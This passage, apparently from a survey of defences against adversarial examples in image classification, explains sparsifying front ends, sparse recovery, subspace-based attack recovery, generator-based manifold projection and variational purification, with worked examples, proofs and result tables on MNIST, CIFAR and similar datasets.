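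The clean image lies entirely in the kept patterns, so w and Pw give it the same score. The remainder, w − Pw = (2.25, −2.75, 0.25, 0.25), does not affect this score, but it accounts for most of an undefended classifier's sensitivity to the attack. An exactly sparse image is certified if the position condition holds and its clean score exceeds ε‖Pw‖₁. In the two-step pattern, the position condition proves step (a) and the score condition proves step (b).

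The front end does not help every linear classifier. Let K = 2, with ψ₁ and ψ₃ as the kept patterns, and let the classifier read only the first pixel, with w = (1, 0, 0, 0). Then Pw = (0.75, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.5. The attacker can change the score through all four pixels, and the largest possible change in the score is 1.5 times as large as without the defence.

Marzi and colleagues therefore prove their main results for an average over classifiers. They assume that the weights are independent random draws from one distribution with mean and median zero. Without a defence, the effect of the best attack grows in proportion to n. With the front end, the effect of an attack designed against the weights alone grows in proportion to K, so the defence scales the effect by a factor of K/n. If the attacker also knows the front end, the factor is K/n times a power of log n, as long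 as the weights are bounded and the ℓ1 norms of the kept patterns grow no faster than log n. Real weights, however, depend on the images, because training gives weight to the patterns that distinguish the classes. Changes to those patterns pass through the front end. The theorems explain why sparsity tends to help, but measuring the benefit for a particular trained classifier requires computing ‖Pw‖₁.

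Marzi and colleagues tested the defence with a linear support vector machine on the digits 3 and 7 from MNIST. They kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, about 16 of 784, and retrained the classifier on images processed by the front end. The attack budget was 0.25 with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, or 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | What the attacker knew | Accuracy without the front end | Accuracy with the front end |
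|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Grey-box ("semi-white box") | Weights and true label | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box | Weights, true label and front end | 0% | 94.62% |

These figures are empirical. The white-box attack follows the formula above, which is optimal only when the kept positions stay fixed, and Marzi and colleagues report that this condition was "approximately satisfied". When they kept more coefficients, the white-box attack did less damage than the grey-box one, which would be impossible if the white-box attack were optimal. In that setting, the white-box attack targeted patterns that the front end no longer kept. The proofs also assume an orthonormal basis, but the Cohen–Daubechies–Feauveau 9/7 wavelet used in this experiment is not exactly orthonormal.

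A longer paper from the same group, *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), uses the orthonormal Daubechies-5 wavelet for the digit pair and reports 95.37% accuracy under the white-box attack at a budget of 0.1 on the usual scale. It also compares the positions of the coefficients kept before and after the attack. For most images these largely coincided, and the overlap was nearly the same whether the defence failed or succeeded, so a shift in positions was not the main cause of the errors.

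The same paper extends the argument to neural networks. A network of ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, is linear as long as no unit switches between the two states. The front end then reduces the effect of an attack as it does for a linear classifier. An attack that switches many units has a second effect that the theory does not bound. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove only that, again for random weights, a sufficiently small step leaves nearly all units unswitched.

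The experiments show that this gap matters. In a short companion paper, *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018), a four-layer network classifying all ten digits kept 84.04% accuracy at a budget of 0.25 under an attack based on the linear approximation. The longer paper used a smaller budget of 0.2 but a stronger attack, with 100 random starting points and repeated updates of the kept positions. Accuracy was 61.04% with the front end and 5.12% without it.

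### Recovering an image after a few pixels change

Keeping the largest coefficients fails badly against an attacker who can change only a few pixels but by any amount. One extremely bright pixel alters every DCT coefficient, and the K largest may then describe that pixel more than the image. Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (*Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, 2018) counter this ℓ0 attack by estimating the image and the attack together. They assume that the clean image is approximately K-sparse in a frequency basis and that the attacker changed at most t pixels.

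Their method, iterative hard thresholding, starts with both estimates at zero and repeats two steps:

1. Subtract the current estimate of the attack from the input and keep the K largest coefficients of the result. This is the new estimate of the image.
2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from the input and keep the t largest pixels of the result. This is the new estimate of the attack.

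Suppose the clean image is again (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), and the attacker raises the first pixel to 2.8. Let K = t = 1, and use the Hadamard basis, which contains ψ₁ and three other patterns with entries of ±1/2. Keeping the largest coefficient once gives a uniform image of brightness 1.3. Over the next four rounds, the estimated brightness is 0.6, 0.925, 0.75 and 0.831, and it then converges to 0.8. It would still converge to 0.8 if the attacker had raised the pixel to 1,000, but it would take more rounds.

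The proof uses the uncertainty principle that an image made of few frequency patterns must spread over many pixels. Let c be a constant such that no entry of any basis pattern exceeds √(c/n). Then no pixel of a K-sparse image can exceed √(cK/n) times the image's ℓ2 length. The overlap between such an image and a change to t pixels is at most √(cKt/n) times the product of their lengths. When Kt is small compared with n, the two are almost perpendicular, so the image cannot resemble the change.

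This requirement is the opposite of the one for the sparsifying front end, where concentrated patterns worked best. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019) extend the method in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* and mention wavelets among the bases it covers. But the finest Haar patterns have entries of 1/√2 however large the image is, so c is at least n/2 and the theorem for iterative hard thresholding never applies.

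Let r be the ℓ2 length of the part of the clean image outside its K largest coefficients. Bafna and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, each coefficient of the recovered image is within a constant times r√(t/n) of its value in the clean image reduced to those K coefficients. The total ℓ2 error is at most a constant times r√(Kt/n). If the image is exactly K-sparse, r is zero, and the method recovers it completely however large the changes were. Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out that the theorem's statement omits a condition its proof needs, namely that t is at most a constant times n/K.

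Dhaliwal and Hambrook give explicit constants and add theorems for other attacks. They also use two other recovery methods, basis pursuit and the Dantzig selector. Basis pursuit finds the coefficients with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the input to within a stated ℓ2 error. The Dantzig selector does the same but limits the error in each coefficient separately.

| Attack | Method | Condition | Bound on the ℓ2 error |
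|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, up to t pixels | Iterative hard thresholding | 27cKt/n < 1 | τr in the limit, with τ = √3·√(1 + 2√(cKt/n)) / (1 − √(27cKt/n)) |
| ℓ0, up to t pixels | Basis pursuit | θ < 1 and cKt/n < 1, with θ = √(c(K + t)·max(K, t)/n) / (1 − √(cKt/n)) | A multiple of r that grows without limit as θ approaches 1 |
| ℓ2, up to ε | Basis pursuit | Clean image exactly K-sparse | 6ε |
| ℓ∞, up to ε, changing no coefficient by more than η | Dantzig selector | Clean image exactly K-sparse | 6√K·η |

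The ℓ0 conditions allow very few changed pixels. With n = 784, as on MNIST, K = 10, and c = 1 (the smallest value any basis can have), the guarantee covers up to 2 changed pixels for iterative hard thresholding and up to 12 for basis pursuit. The basis pursuit guarantee is weak, though, because the bound is already about 60 times r at t = 8. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients on MNIST, and with K = 40 neither condition allows even one changed pixel. They used the two-dimensional DCT, for which c is close to 4, and this makes the conditions stricter still. When Dhaliwal and Hambrook measured recovery from ℓ0 attacks, the attack budgets averaged about 1.5 pixels per colour channel for iterative hard thresholding and 4 for basis pursuit.

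The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ theorems have a different weakness, which is that they guarantee less than leaving the attacked input unchanged would. An ℓ2 attack of size at most ε leaves the input within ε of the clean image, but the error bound after recovery is 6ε. For ℓ∞ attacks, η can be as large as √n·ε. On MNIST with ε = 0.1 and K = 40, the bound is then about 106, although no two images with pixels between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart in ℓ2 distance. Dhaliwal and Hambrook therefore add a constraint that keeps every pixel of the recovered image within 2ε of the clean one, but every pixel of the attacked input is already within ε.

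Better proofs could tighten these constants but could not eliminate the error. If the attacker darkens all four pixels of (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) to 0.7, the result is another 1-sparse image with no sign of an attack. Bafna and colleagues note that no algorithm can recover the image well after an ℓ∞ attack. An ℓ0 attack is easier to undo because a change to a few pixels does not look like a sparse image.

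### From a small error to the right class

A bound R on the recovery error proves only step (a), where S(x) is a ball of radius R. Step (b) needs a further condition on F.

For a linear classifier, the extra condition is that the clean score must be more than R‖w‖₂ from the decision threshold, because an error of ℓ2 length R can change the score by at most that amount. With the weights (3, −2, 1, 1), ‖w‖₂ is √15, or about 3.87, so a clean score of 2.4 is safe for any R below about 0.62. If the attacker can change the image by at most 0.2 in ℓ2 norm, the undefended classifier is provably right. After basis pursuit, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most 1.2, which is too large to prove that the defended classifier is right.

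Suppose F is a neural network, and the gap between its score for the true label and its score for any other label changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. F then still predicts the true label if every such gap exceeds LR on the clean image. When T recovers only K coefficients, the condition applies to the clean image reduced to those coefficients, so F must classify that reduced image correctly. The theorems of Bafna and colleagues and of Dhaliwal and Hambrook are about images rather than labels, and they include no margin condition.

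Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified images may remain within the recovery error of the clean image, and that an attacker could aim for one of them. They suggest starting the algorithm from random estimates so that the attacker cannot predict which image it will return. This works only if misclassified images are rare near the clean one, which they do not prove. Different starting points must also lead to different results, but the starting point's contribution to the error bound shrinks in every round, so the algorithm may end at the same image each time.

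The experiments used the deterministic version, with networks trained on images reduced to 40 coefficients for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST. The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes up to a fixed number of the pixels that most influence the output. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest set of pixels it can change to cause an error, and the defender knew the size of this set for each image.

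| Data | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA, 30 pixels | 98.7% | 41.0% | 86.1% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | JSMA, 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |

Bafna and colleagues state that these attacks were not designed against their defence. The results therefore show that recovery removes ordinary ℓ0 attacks, often well outside the theorem's conditions, but do not measure accuracy under an adaptive attack.

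### Recovering the class and the attack together

The theorems above assume structure in the clean image but limit only the size or extent of the attack. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, assume structure in both the image and the attack. In their model, the images of each class lie in a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of some fixed images. They add another subspace for each type of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞) on each class. They aim to find the clean image, its class and the type of attack from the attacked input alone. Pal and colleagues also use subspaces, basing certificates on data near a union of them.

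The method groups training images into one block per class. It also attacks these images and groups the resulting perturbations into one block for each combination of class and attack type. It then expresses the input as a weighted sum of the images and perturbations. Many such sums are possible, so it chooses the one that minimises the total of the ℓ2 norms of each block's weights. This tends to set whole blocks to zero while allowing many non-zero weights within the remaining blocks. Ideally, only one class block and one attack block remain.

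In three dimensions, let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the unit vectors along the axes. Images of class 1 lie along e₁, images of class 2 along e₂, and the only type of attack acts along e₃. The attacked input (0.9, 0, 0.2) has exactly one decomposition, 0.9e₁ + 0.2e₃, so the method recovers class 1, the clean image (0.9, 0, 0) and the attack (0, 0, 0.2). The size of the attack does not matter, so (0.9, 0, 200) would give the same clean image.

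If the attack acts along e₁ − e₂ instead, the attacker can turn the clean image e₁ = (1, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.6, 0) by subtracting 0.6(e₁ − e₂). The explanation with the lowest objective value is then 0.4e₁ + 0.6e₂ with no attack, which has a value of 1, while the correct explanation has a value of 1 + 0.6√2, or about 1.85. The method therefore finds no attack and gives class 2 the larger weight. If the attacker subtracts all of e₁ − e₂, the input becomes e₂, a clean image of class 2, and no method could recover the original.

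This example fails even though any two of its three lines meet only at zero, so it is not enough for each pair of subspaces to be separate. Recovery depends on the space that the correct class and the correct attack span together. Here that space is the plane of e₁ and e₂, which contains the other class.

Thaker and colleagues first give an exact condition for success. For every input in the combined space with a non-zero clean part, the smallest objective value achievable with the correct class and attack blocks must be strictly less than the smallest achievable with only other classes and other attack types. In the failed example, e₂ violates this condition because using class 2 gives an objective value of 1, while using the correct blocks gives 1 + √2. The condition also requires the correct class and attack subspaces to meet only at zero, so that the input splits uniquely into image and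 attack. Thaker and colleagues note that the class may still be identifiable if these subspaces overlap, because each attack block belongs to a class.

Checking every input is impossible, so they derive a sufficient condition in terms of angles. For a direction v and a collection of blocks with m columns each, they measure how strongly v aligns with each block D by the ℓ2 length of Dᵀv, divided by √m. The angular distance from v to the collection is the angle whose cosine is the largest of these values. Two quantities then have to satisfy an inequality:

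- The covering radius is the largest angular distance from any direction in the combined space to the correct blocks. It is small when the training examples cover that space well.
- The separation is the smallest angular distance from any direction in the combined space to the blocks of other classes and other attack types.

If the covering radius is smaller than the separation, the method finds the correct class and attack type. In the successful example, the correct columns are e₁ and e₃, and the worst-covered direction lies halfway between them, so the covering radius is 45°. The remaining column e₂ is perpendicular to their plane, so the separation is 90° and the condition holds. In the failed example, e₂ lies in the combined plane, so the separation is 0° and the condition cannot hold. A second theorem weakens the requirement by measuring the separation only at certain extreme points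 of the combined space.

When the method succeeds and the two subspaces intersect only at zero, the recovered image equals the clean one. F then only has to be correct on clean images, with no margin condition. F is also redundant, because the method has already identified the class.

### Attacks outside the assumed subspaces

The assumption that attacks lie in the subspaces is the weak point. Thaker and colleagues justify it for ReLU networks. Within a region where no unit switches on or off, the network is linear, and the gradient of the loss at any point is a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors. The gradient at a test image should therefore be a combination of the gradients at training images in the same region, if the region contains enough of them. This supports the assumption for an ℓ2 attack that takes one step along the gradient.

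The argument does not carry over directly to ℓ∞ attacks, which use only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose two training gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both produce the perturbation (1, 1), up to scale. But the combination (3, 1) − ½(1, 3) = (2.5, −0.5) has the sign vector (1, −1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1). Attacks with many steps can also cross from one linear region to another.

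Thaker and colleagues tested the method on the Extended YaleB collection, which contains faces of 38 people under different lighting, and on MNIST. They chose the faces because images of one person under varying light are known to lie near a low-dimensional subspace. The set of all images of one digit is not a subspace, so MNIST tests the method outside its assumptions. They used iterative gradient attacks. The table's third column gives the accuracy of the method's own classification, and the fourth gives the original network's accuracy on the recovered image.

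| Data and attack | Undefended network | Class found by the method | Network on the recovered image | Attack type found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaleB, ℓ∞ 0.02 | 15.1% | 97% | 93% | 52% |
| YaleB, ℓ2 0.75 | 4.2% | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| YaleB, ℓ1 15 | 53.7% | 96% | 93% | 39% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0.03% | 77.27% | 76.83% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 2.0 | 44.13% | 85.34% | 85.17% | 46% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 10 | 41.98% | 85.97% | 85.85% | 36.6% |

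The method identifies the class far more reliably than the attack type, which random guessing would get right a third of the time. The theorems guarantee that it finds both when their conditions hold, so those conditions, or the assumptions behind them, must fail for many of these images. Part of the gap may arise because the computation allows a small reconstruction error instead of requiring an exact match. On MNIST the blocks contain up to 8,000 columns for images with 784 pixels, so many combinations of columns reproduce the same input, and the method recovers the correct one only if it has the lowest objective value.

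The method averaged 82.82% accuracy over the three MNIST attacks, 15 percentage points above the best network trained against all three types and 9 points above a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks alone. The ℓ∞-trained network did better than the method on ℓ∞ attacks, with 90.3% accuracy. Taking the class directly from the method lowered accuracy on clean MNIST images from 98.99% to 94%, but running the original network on the recovered images avoided this loss.

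Thaker and colleagues also tested the method on three attacks that had not been used to generate any of the columns. It kept 74.3% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with momentum and about 87% under each of two ℓ2 attacks. A simpler version without any attack blocks did slightly better on the ℓ2 attacks, at about 89%, so the method's robustness to those attacks did not come from the attack model.

The model assumes that an attack maximises the loss of the base classifier. An adaptive attacker would also target the recovery method and has no reason to stay within the assumed subspaces. In the three-dimensional example where recovery succeeded, an attacker could instead add (−0.5, 0.5, 0) to the clean image (0.9, 0, 0), producing (0.4, 0.5, 0). The method would decompose this into a mixture of the two classes, with class 2 the larger, and detect no attack. This change has an ℓ2 length of only 0.71,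 while a change of 200 along e₃ would have had no effect.

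## Projecting inputs onto the set of natural data

The subspaces of Thaker and colleagues are flat, so a weighted sum of two images in a subspace is also in that subspace. Photographs rarely behave like this, since the average of two cat pictures is usually a blur. A more flexible assumption is that natural inputs lie on or near a data manifold, a set that may curve and has far fewer dimensions than the input has values. For example, a circle in the plane is a one-dimensional manifold, because one number, the angle, fixes a point on it. Each class has its own manifold. If an attack pushes an input off its manifold, the obvious repair is to move it back to the nearest point on the manifold.

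Nobody has a formula for the set of natural images, so defenders approximate it with a generator G, a network trained to turn random vectors, called latent vectors, into realistic inputs. Ilyas and colleagues (2017) named the resulting defence "invert and classify", and Defense-GAN (2018) works the same way. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, describe the common method:

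1. Draw a random latent vector v.
2. Adjust v step by step to reduce the distance between G(v) and the input.
3. Give the final G(v) to the base classifier.

The search in step 2 can stop at a poor solution, so the defender may repeat it from several starting points and keep the closest output.

### When the true manifold is available

Suppose first that T could find the nearest point of the true manifold. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) analyses the manifold's geometry using the decision axis, the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes and no closer to any other. The smallest distance from the manifold to the decision axis, ρ, is what the paper calls the reach. It equals half the class separation, because the midpoint between the two closest points of different classes lies on the axis, and any axis point at distance r from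 two classes shows that those classes are at most 2r apart.

For two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, one per class, the decision axis in ℓ2 is the circle of radius 2, so ρ = 1. An attacker with ε = 0.6 can move (1, 0) to (1.5, 0.3). The nearest point on either circle is then about (0.98, 0.20), which is on the correct circle but differs from the original point. In general, projection returns a point of the correct class whenever ε is below ρ, and this point lies within 2ε of the clean input. F must therefore classify all natural inputs in that neighbourhood correctly, because an attacker can aim for one that it mislabels.

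There is some evidence that attacks on ordinary networks leave the manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two circles placed in spaces with up to 500 extra dimensions, then attacked the networks with a single gradient step. Between 88% and 97% of the perturbations pointed within 10 degrees of a direction perpendicular to the circles. Projection cancels perturbations in those directions, so an adaptive attacker has no reason to keep to them.

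A defence's robustness also depends on the distance it uses to find the nearest point. For concentric spheres of radius 1 and 3 in 784 dimensions, the paper's formula gives an ℓ2 distance of only 0.098 between the inner sphere and one point of the ℓ∞ decision axis. A defence that finds the nearest point in ℓ∞ can therefore fail against an ℓ2 change of just over 0.098, while one that uses ℓ2 withstands any ℓ2 change below 1.

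### Using training examples in place of the manifold

The simplest approximation to the manifold is the training set itself. T replaces the input with the nearest training example, and F looks up that example's label. This is nearest-neighbour classification, and Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that it is right on every attacked input if the examples are dense enough. Suppose every point of the manifold has a training example within distance δ. The condition is

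δ < 2(ρ − ε).

They also allow equality, which can produce a tie. For the proof, let x be a clean input of class A, and let z be an attacked version of x within ε of x.

- Some training example lies within δ of x. Since δ is less than 2ρ, this example belongs to class A, and by the triangle inequality it is at most ε + δ from z.
- Any example of another class is at least 2ρ from x, and so at least 2ρ − ε from z.

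The condition makes ε + δ smaller than 2ρ − ε, so the nearest example to z belongs to class A.

On the two circles with ε = 0.6, every point needs a training example less than 0.8 away on the same circle. Four equally spaced examples on the inner circle and twelve on the outer one are enough. An attacked point is then less than 1.4 from an example on its own circle and at least 1.4 from any on the other. If the inner circle had examples only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the attacker could move (0, 1) to (0, 1.6), which is about 1.89 from both inner examples but only 1.4 from an outer example at (0, 3), so the rule would misclassify it.

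The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The proof allows for an attack that moves the input straight away from the nearest example, whereas an attack towards the other circle moves the input at right angles to its own circle. A direct calculation shows that any δ below 1 is enough on the inner circle and below about 1.41 on the outer one, so seven outer examples would do instead of twelve. A second theorem covers noisy training examples that lie up to τ from the manifold. It limits δ to at most 2(ρ − ε) − τ, so noise of 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.8 to 0.7.

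The number of examples needed does not depend on the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially with the manifold's dimension k. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that a regular grid covers a flat k-dimensional cube of side L with about (√k·L/2δ)^k examples. For L = 10 and δ = 0.8, this is 78 examples in two dimensions, about 530,000 in five and about 9 trillion in ten. Other arrangements can use fewer examples than a grid, but comparing volumes shows that any arrangement in ten dimensions needs at least 37 billion.

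They compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within distance ρ of each training example. This training requires δ to be at most ρ − ε, or 0.4 on the circles. For two parallel flat manifolds, it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many examples as the nearest-neighbour rule. In an experiment with two parallel planes a distance of 2 apart, every point on the planes was within 1 of one of the 450 training examples. The theorem then guarantees that the nearest-neighbour rule is correct up to ε = 0.5, and the rule made no errors at any ε tested. Adversarially trained networks were less robust even with 6,498 examples.

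The MNIST results are harder to interpret. Under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5, the nearest-neighbour rule kept 78% accuracy while an adversarially trained network fell to 0%, but the attack targeted the network. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell then designed an attack that moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes, which did fool the nearest-neighbour rule. The sampling condition almost certainly fails on MNIST. If it held, even with no attack, every digit image would have a training image closer than the class separation, and the rule would make no errors on clean images. Park and colleagues found that in ℓ∞ the rule misclassifies about a fifth of them.

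### A generator that joins the classes

A generator can produce inputs that are not in the training set, so it might fill the gaps between training examples. Suppose it is accurate to within τ, meaning that every natural input has a generator output within τ and every output has a natural input within τ. If an attacked input z is within ε of a natural input x, the nearest output to z is at most ε + τ from z, and so at most 2ε + τ from x. The natural input near that output is then at most 2ε + 2τ from x. If ε + τ is less than ρ, this distance is less than the class separation, so the projected input is near a natural input of the right class.

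A single continuous generator with a connected latent space cannot meet this condition. A set is connected if it does not split into separate pieces, and a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. The latent space is usually the set of all vectors of some length, which is connected, so the generator's outputs form one piece, while the classes form several. If some outputs are closest to one class and others to another, some output is equally close to two classes. That output lies on the decision axis, at least ρ from every natural input, so τ is at least ρ and no budget satisfies the condition.

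Jang and colleagues formulate this mismatch in terms of probability density, which lets them include noisy data. If the classes are far enough apart relative to the noise, the region where the density exceeds a suitable threshold contains all the class manifolds without connecting any two of them. They apply this to generators whose latent vectors come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. If the mixture has fewer components than the data has separate manifolds, the high-density region of a continuous generator's outputs cannot have the same number of pieces as that of the data. They conclude that the generator assigns high density to some point where the data distribution does not.

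The theorem about generators is too strong as stated. Its proof assumes that high-density latent vectors produce high-density outputs, but the output density also depends on how much G stretches the space. In one dimension, a continuous increasing function can turn a single bell curve into a distribution with two well-separated humps, matching its high-density regions exactly. The outputs still form a connected set, so some of them lie in the gap, even if a random draw seldom produces one. These outputs are enough to undermine the defence, because it searches for the closest output rather than a likely one.

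In the two-circle example, suppose the generator can produce every point on both circles and every point on the straight line from (1, 0) to (3, 0). Let F be a classifier that answers "inner" up to radius 1.5 and "outer" beyond it, which is correct on all clean inputs. An attacker with ε = 0.6 moves (1, 0) to (1.6, 0). Projecting onto the circles alone would return (1, 0), but the generator can produce (1.6, 0), so T leaves it unchanged and F answers "outer". The same attack fails at (0, 1), far from the connecting line, because T moves (0, 1.6) back to (0, 1). One such line is enough for an attack to succeed, but only on inputs near it. If F switched at radius 2 instead, it would classify (1.6, 0) correctly, but it would also withstand every attack with ε < 1 without any projection.

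### One latent component for each class

Jang and colleagues propose giving each class its own Gaussian in the latent space and training the generator to match each Gaussian to its class. For each input, the defence searches once from each Gaussian, with a penalty for latent vectors unlikely under that Gaussian, and keeps the result closest to the input. This also avoids a second kind of failure, in which a search that starts on the wrong class's manifold gets stuck there.

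They tested the method on three artificial datasets in the plane: two interlocking half-circles ("two moons"), three spirals, and two concentric circles. They moved each point 0.2 at right angles to the manifold, projected it with each generator, and measured the distance from the projection to the original point.

| Dataset | Average error, ordinary generator | Average error, class-aware generator |
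|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

The class-aware generator's error was more than 70% lower than the ordinary generator's on each dataset. But if all the distances are on the same scale, leaving the attacked point alone would have given an error of 0.2. Compared with that baseline, the ordinary generator increased the error on every dataset, and the class-aware one helped only slightly on two of the three. The experiment measured distances rather than accuracy, and the perturbations were not adaptive.

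The remedy does not restore the guarantee either. A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so the latent space is still connected, and only the penalty keeps the search out of the gaps. In one trial with the two moons, Jang and colleagues placed the two Gaussians side by side instead of one above the other, and the trained generator joined the classes again. Even with the right number of pieces, the high-density region can have the wrong shape. On the concentric circles, the class-aware generator's region had two pieces, but neither formed a closed ring, because the generators are invertible and an invertible continuous function cannot turn a solid blob into a ring.

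An invertible generator poses a further difficulty because it can output every point in the plane. An exact search for the closest output would return the attacked input unchanged, so only the penalty on unlikely latent vectors provides any defence.

### How much projection widens the margin

Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, measure the benefit of projection using a classifier's Euclidean margin, the smallest ℓ2 change to an input that alters the classifier's output. They compare it with the manifold margin, which is half the length of the shortest path along the manifold between two inputs that the classifier labels differently. The manifold projection margin is the Euclidean margin of the classifier with the projection included.

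The proof covers a linear classifier and data in an r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. If the classifier's boundary has a random orientation, the ratio of the Euclidean margin to the manifold margin is at most √(r/d) on average. For r = 16 and d = 784, this bound is 1/7. The Euclidean margin is smaller because an unrestricted attacker can move straight towards the boundary, while an attacker confined to the subspace usually meets it at an angle.

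Suppose the data lie on the horizontal axis of the plane and the classifier takes the sign of x₁ + 3x₂. The point (1, 0) is 1/√10, or about 0.32, from the boundary, so an attack of that size can change the answer. Projection onto the horizontal axis sets x₂ to zero, and the attacker must then lower x₁ by 1. Such a projection never makes the classifier more vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks, because an orthogonal projection cannot lengthen a perturbation in ℓ2. The previous section's example of a projection that made a linear classifier more vulnerable concerned ℓ∞ attacks.

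On curved or separated manifolds, the manifold margin can greatly overstate the protection. No path along the data joins the two concentric circles, so a classifier that labels both correctly has an infinite manifold margin. Exact projection still fails once an attack moves a point across the circle of radius 2, so the defended classifier's margin is only 1. Chen, Li and Zhang illustrate the curved case with diagrams but prove the comparison only for subspaces.

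Their full method also corrects the values inside the network. At each layer, an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, approximates the projection onto the set of values that clean inputs produce. The defence chooses corrections that bring the values close to this set, with a weight c that discourages large corrections. If every layer is linear and preserves lengths, the squared error after t layers is exactly

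α^(2t)·(perpendicular part)² + (parallel part)², with α = c/(1 + c).

The perpendicular part of the attack is at right angles to the manifold, and the parallel part lies along it. With c = 1, a perpendicular part of 0.5 and a parallel part of 0.1, the total error falls from 0.51 to about 0.12 after three layers. It cannot fall below 0.1, because the corrections do not change the parallel part. A second theorem extends the bound to nonlinear networks when the attack is small enough, adding a term that grows with the square of the attack's size. Like the sparse-recovery theorems, both theorems bound the distance from the clean values but do not guarantee the correct label.

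### Purification by reducing the reconstruction error

The variational purification of Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, includes the label in its theorem. An encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, a decoder turns that vector back into an image, and a classifier reads the label from the vector. The theorem makes three assumptions about a clean image x:

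- An ideal classifier, comparable to human vision, gives the right label to every image within τ of x.
- The decoder rebuilds x with an error of κ, which is less than τ.
- For every latent vector, the actual classifier gives the label that the ideal classifier would give to the decoded image. They call this semantic consistency.

Suppose the attack is no larger than (τ − κ)/2. The defence then looks for a correction, within the same bound, that brings the image's reconstruction error to at most κ. Subtracting the attack is one such correction, since it gives an error of exactly κ. The defence may find a different one, but the corrected image is still at most τ − κ from x, and its reconstruction is at most κ further away. The reconstruction is therefore within τ of x, so the ideal classifier labels it correctly, and by semantic consistency the actual classifier gives the same label.

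With τ = 85/255 and κ = 15/255, the attack and the correction can each be up to 35/255. Even a perfect decoder raises this only to 42.5/255, half of τ, because the correction may push the image in the same direction as the attack. According to the paper, people still recognise MNIST digits after an ℓ∞ change of 85/255. The paper's MNIST experiments use attacks of up to 50/255, which the theorem covers only if τ is at least 100/255. The paper also reports that, with larger attacks, purification could change which digit the image showed.

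No one can compute τ or check semantic consistency for every latent vector, so the theorem provides no certificate for an actual image. Yang, Xu and colleagues encourage consistency by training the encoder, decoder and classifier together as a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a distribution of latent vectors. At test time they adjust the image to increase the evidence lower bound, which is higher when the reconstruction is accurate and the latent distribution is close to a standard Gaussian. This bound replaces the reconstruction error in the theorem, and a gradient search from 16 random starting points replaces the exact search.

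The table gives their results for ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255. AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, targeted the classifier without the purification step. The adaptive attack ran the purification but treated it as the identity function when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done.

| Data and network | Clean, no purification | Clean, purified | AutoAttack, purified | Adaptive attack, purified |
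|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small ResNet | 95.27% | 86.29% | 73.47% | 64.70% |
| CIFAR-10, small ResNet | 91.82% | 77.97% | 58.78% | 47.43% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.82% | 85.12% | 63.16% | 57.15% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet-50 | 72.37% | 42.96% | 26.13% | 16.87% |
| CelebA (gender of faces, 64 × 64), ResNet-50 | 97.86% | 95.36% | 90.34% | 73.77% |

Without purification, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every network in the table to below 0.4%. Purification substantially lowers clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, where Yang, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of training images per class. An attack that follows the purification steps more closely might lower the figures in the last column.

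A comparison with ordinary autoencoders, whose classifiers need not agree with their decoders, supports the assumption of semantic consistency. The small networks were trained both as variational and as ordinary autoencoders. When purification minimised only the reconstruction error, the variational versions kept 66.68% accuracy on SVHN and 43.02% on CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack, while the ordinary ones kept 7.65% and 0.70%.

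## Adding noise, denoising and taking a vote

The theorems about projection depend on how closely a generator matches natural data, which nobody can check for real photographs. Randomized smoothing does not need this assumption. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most common label. The size of the majority determines an ℓ2 radius within which no attack can change the result.

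Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first such radius with tools from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues then proved a larger one. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derived the largest radius provable from the vote shares alone.

### From a majority to a radius

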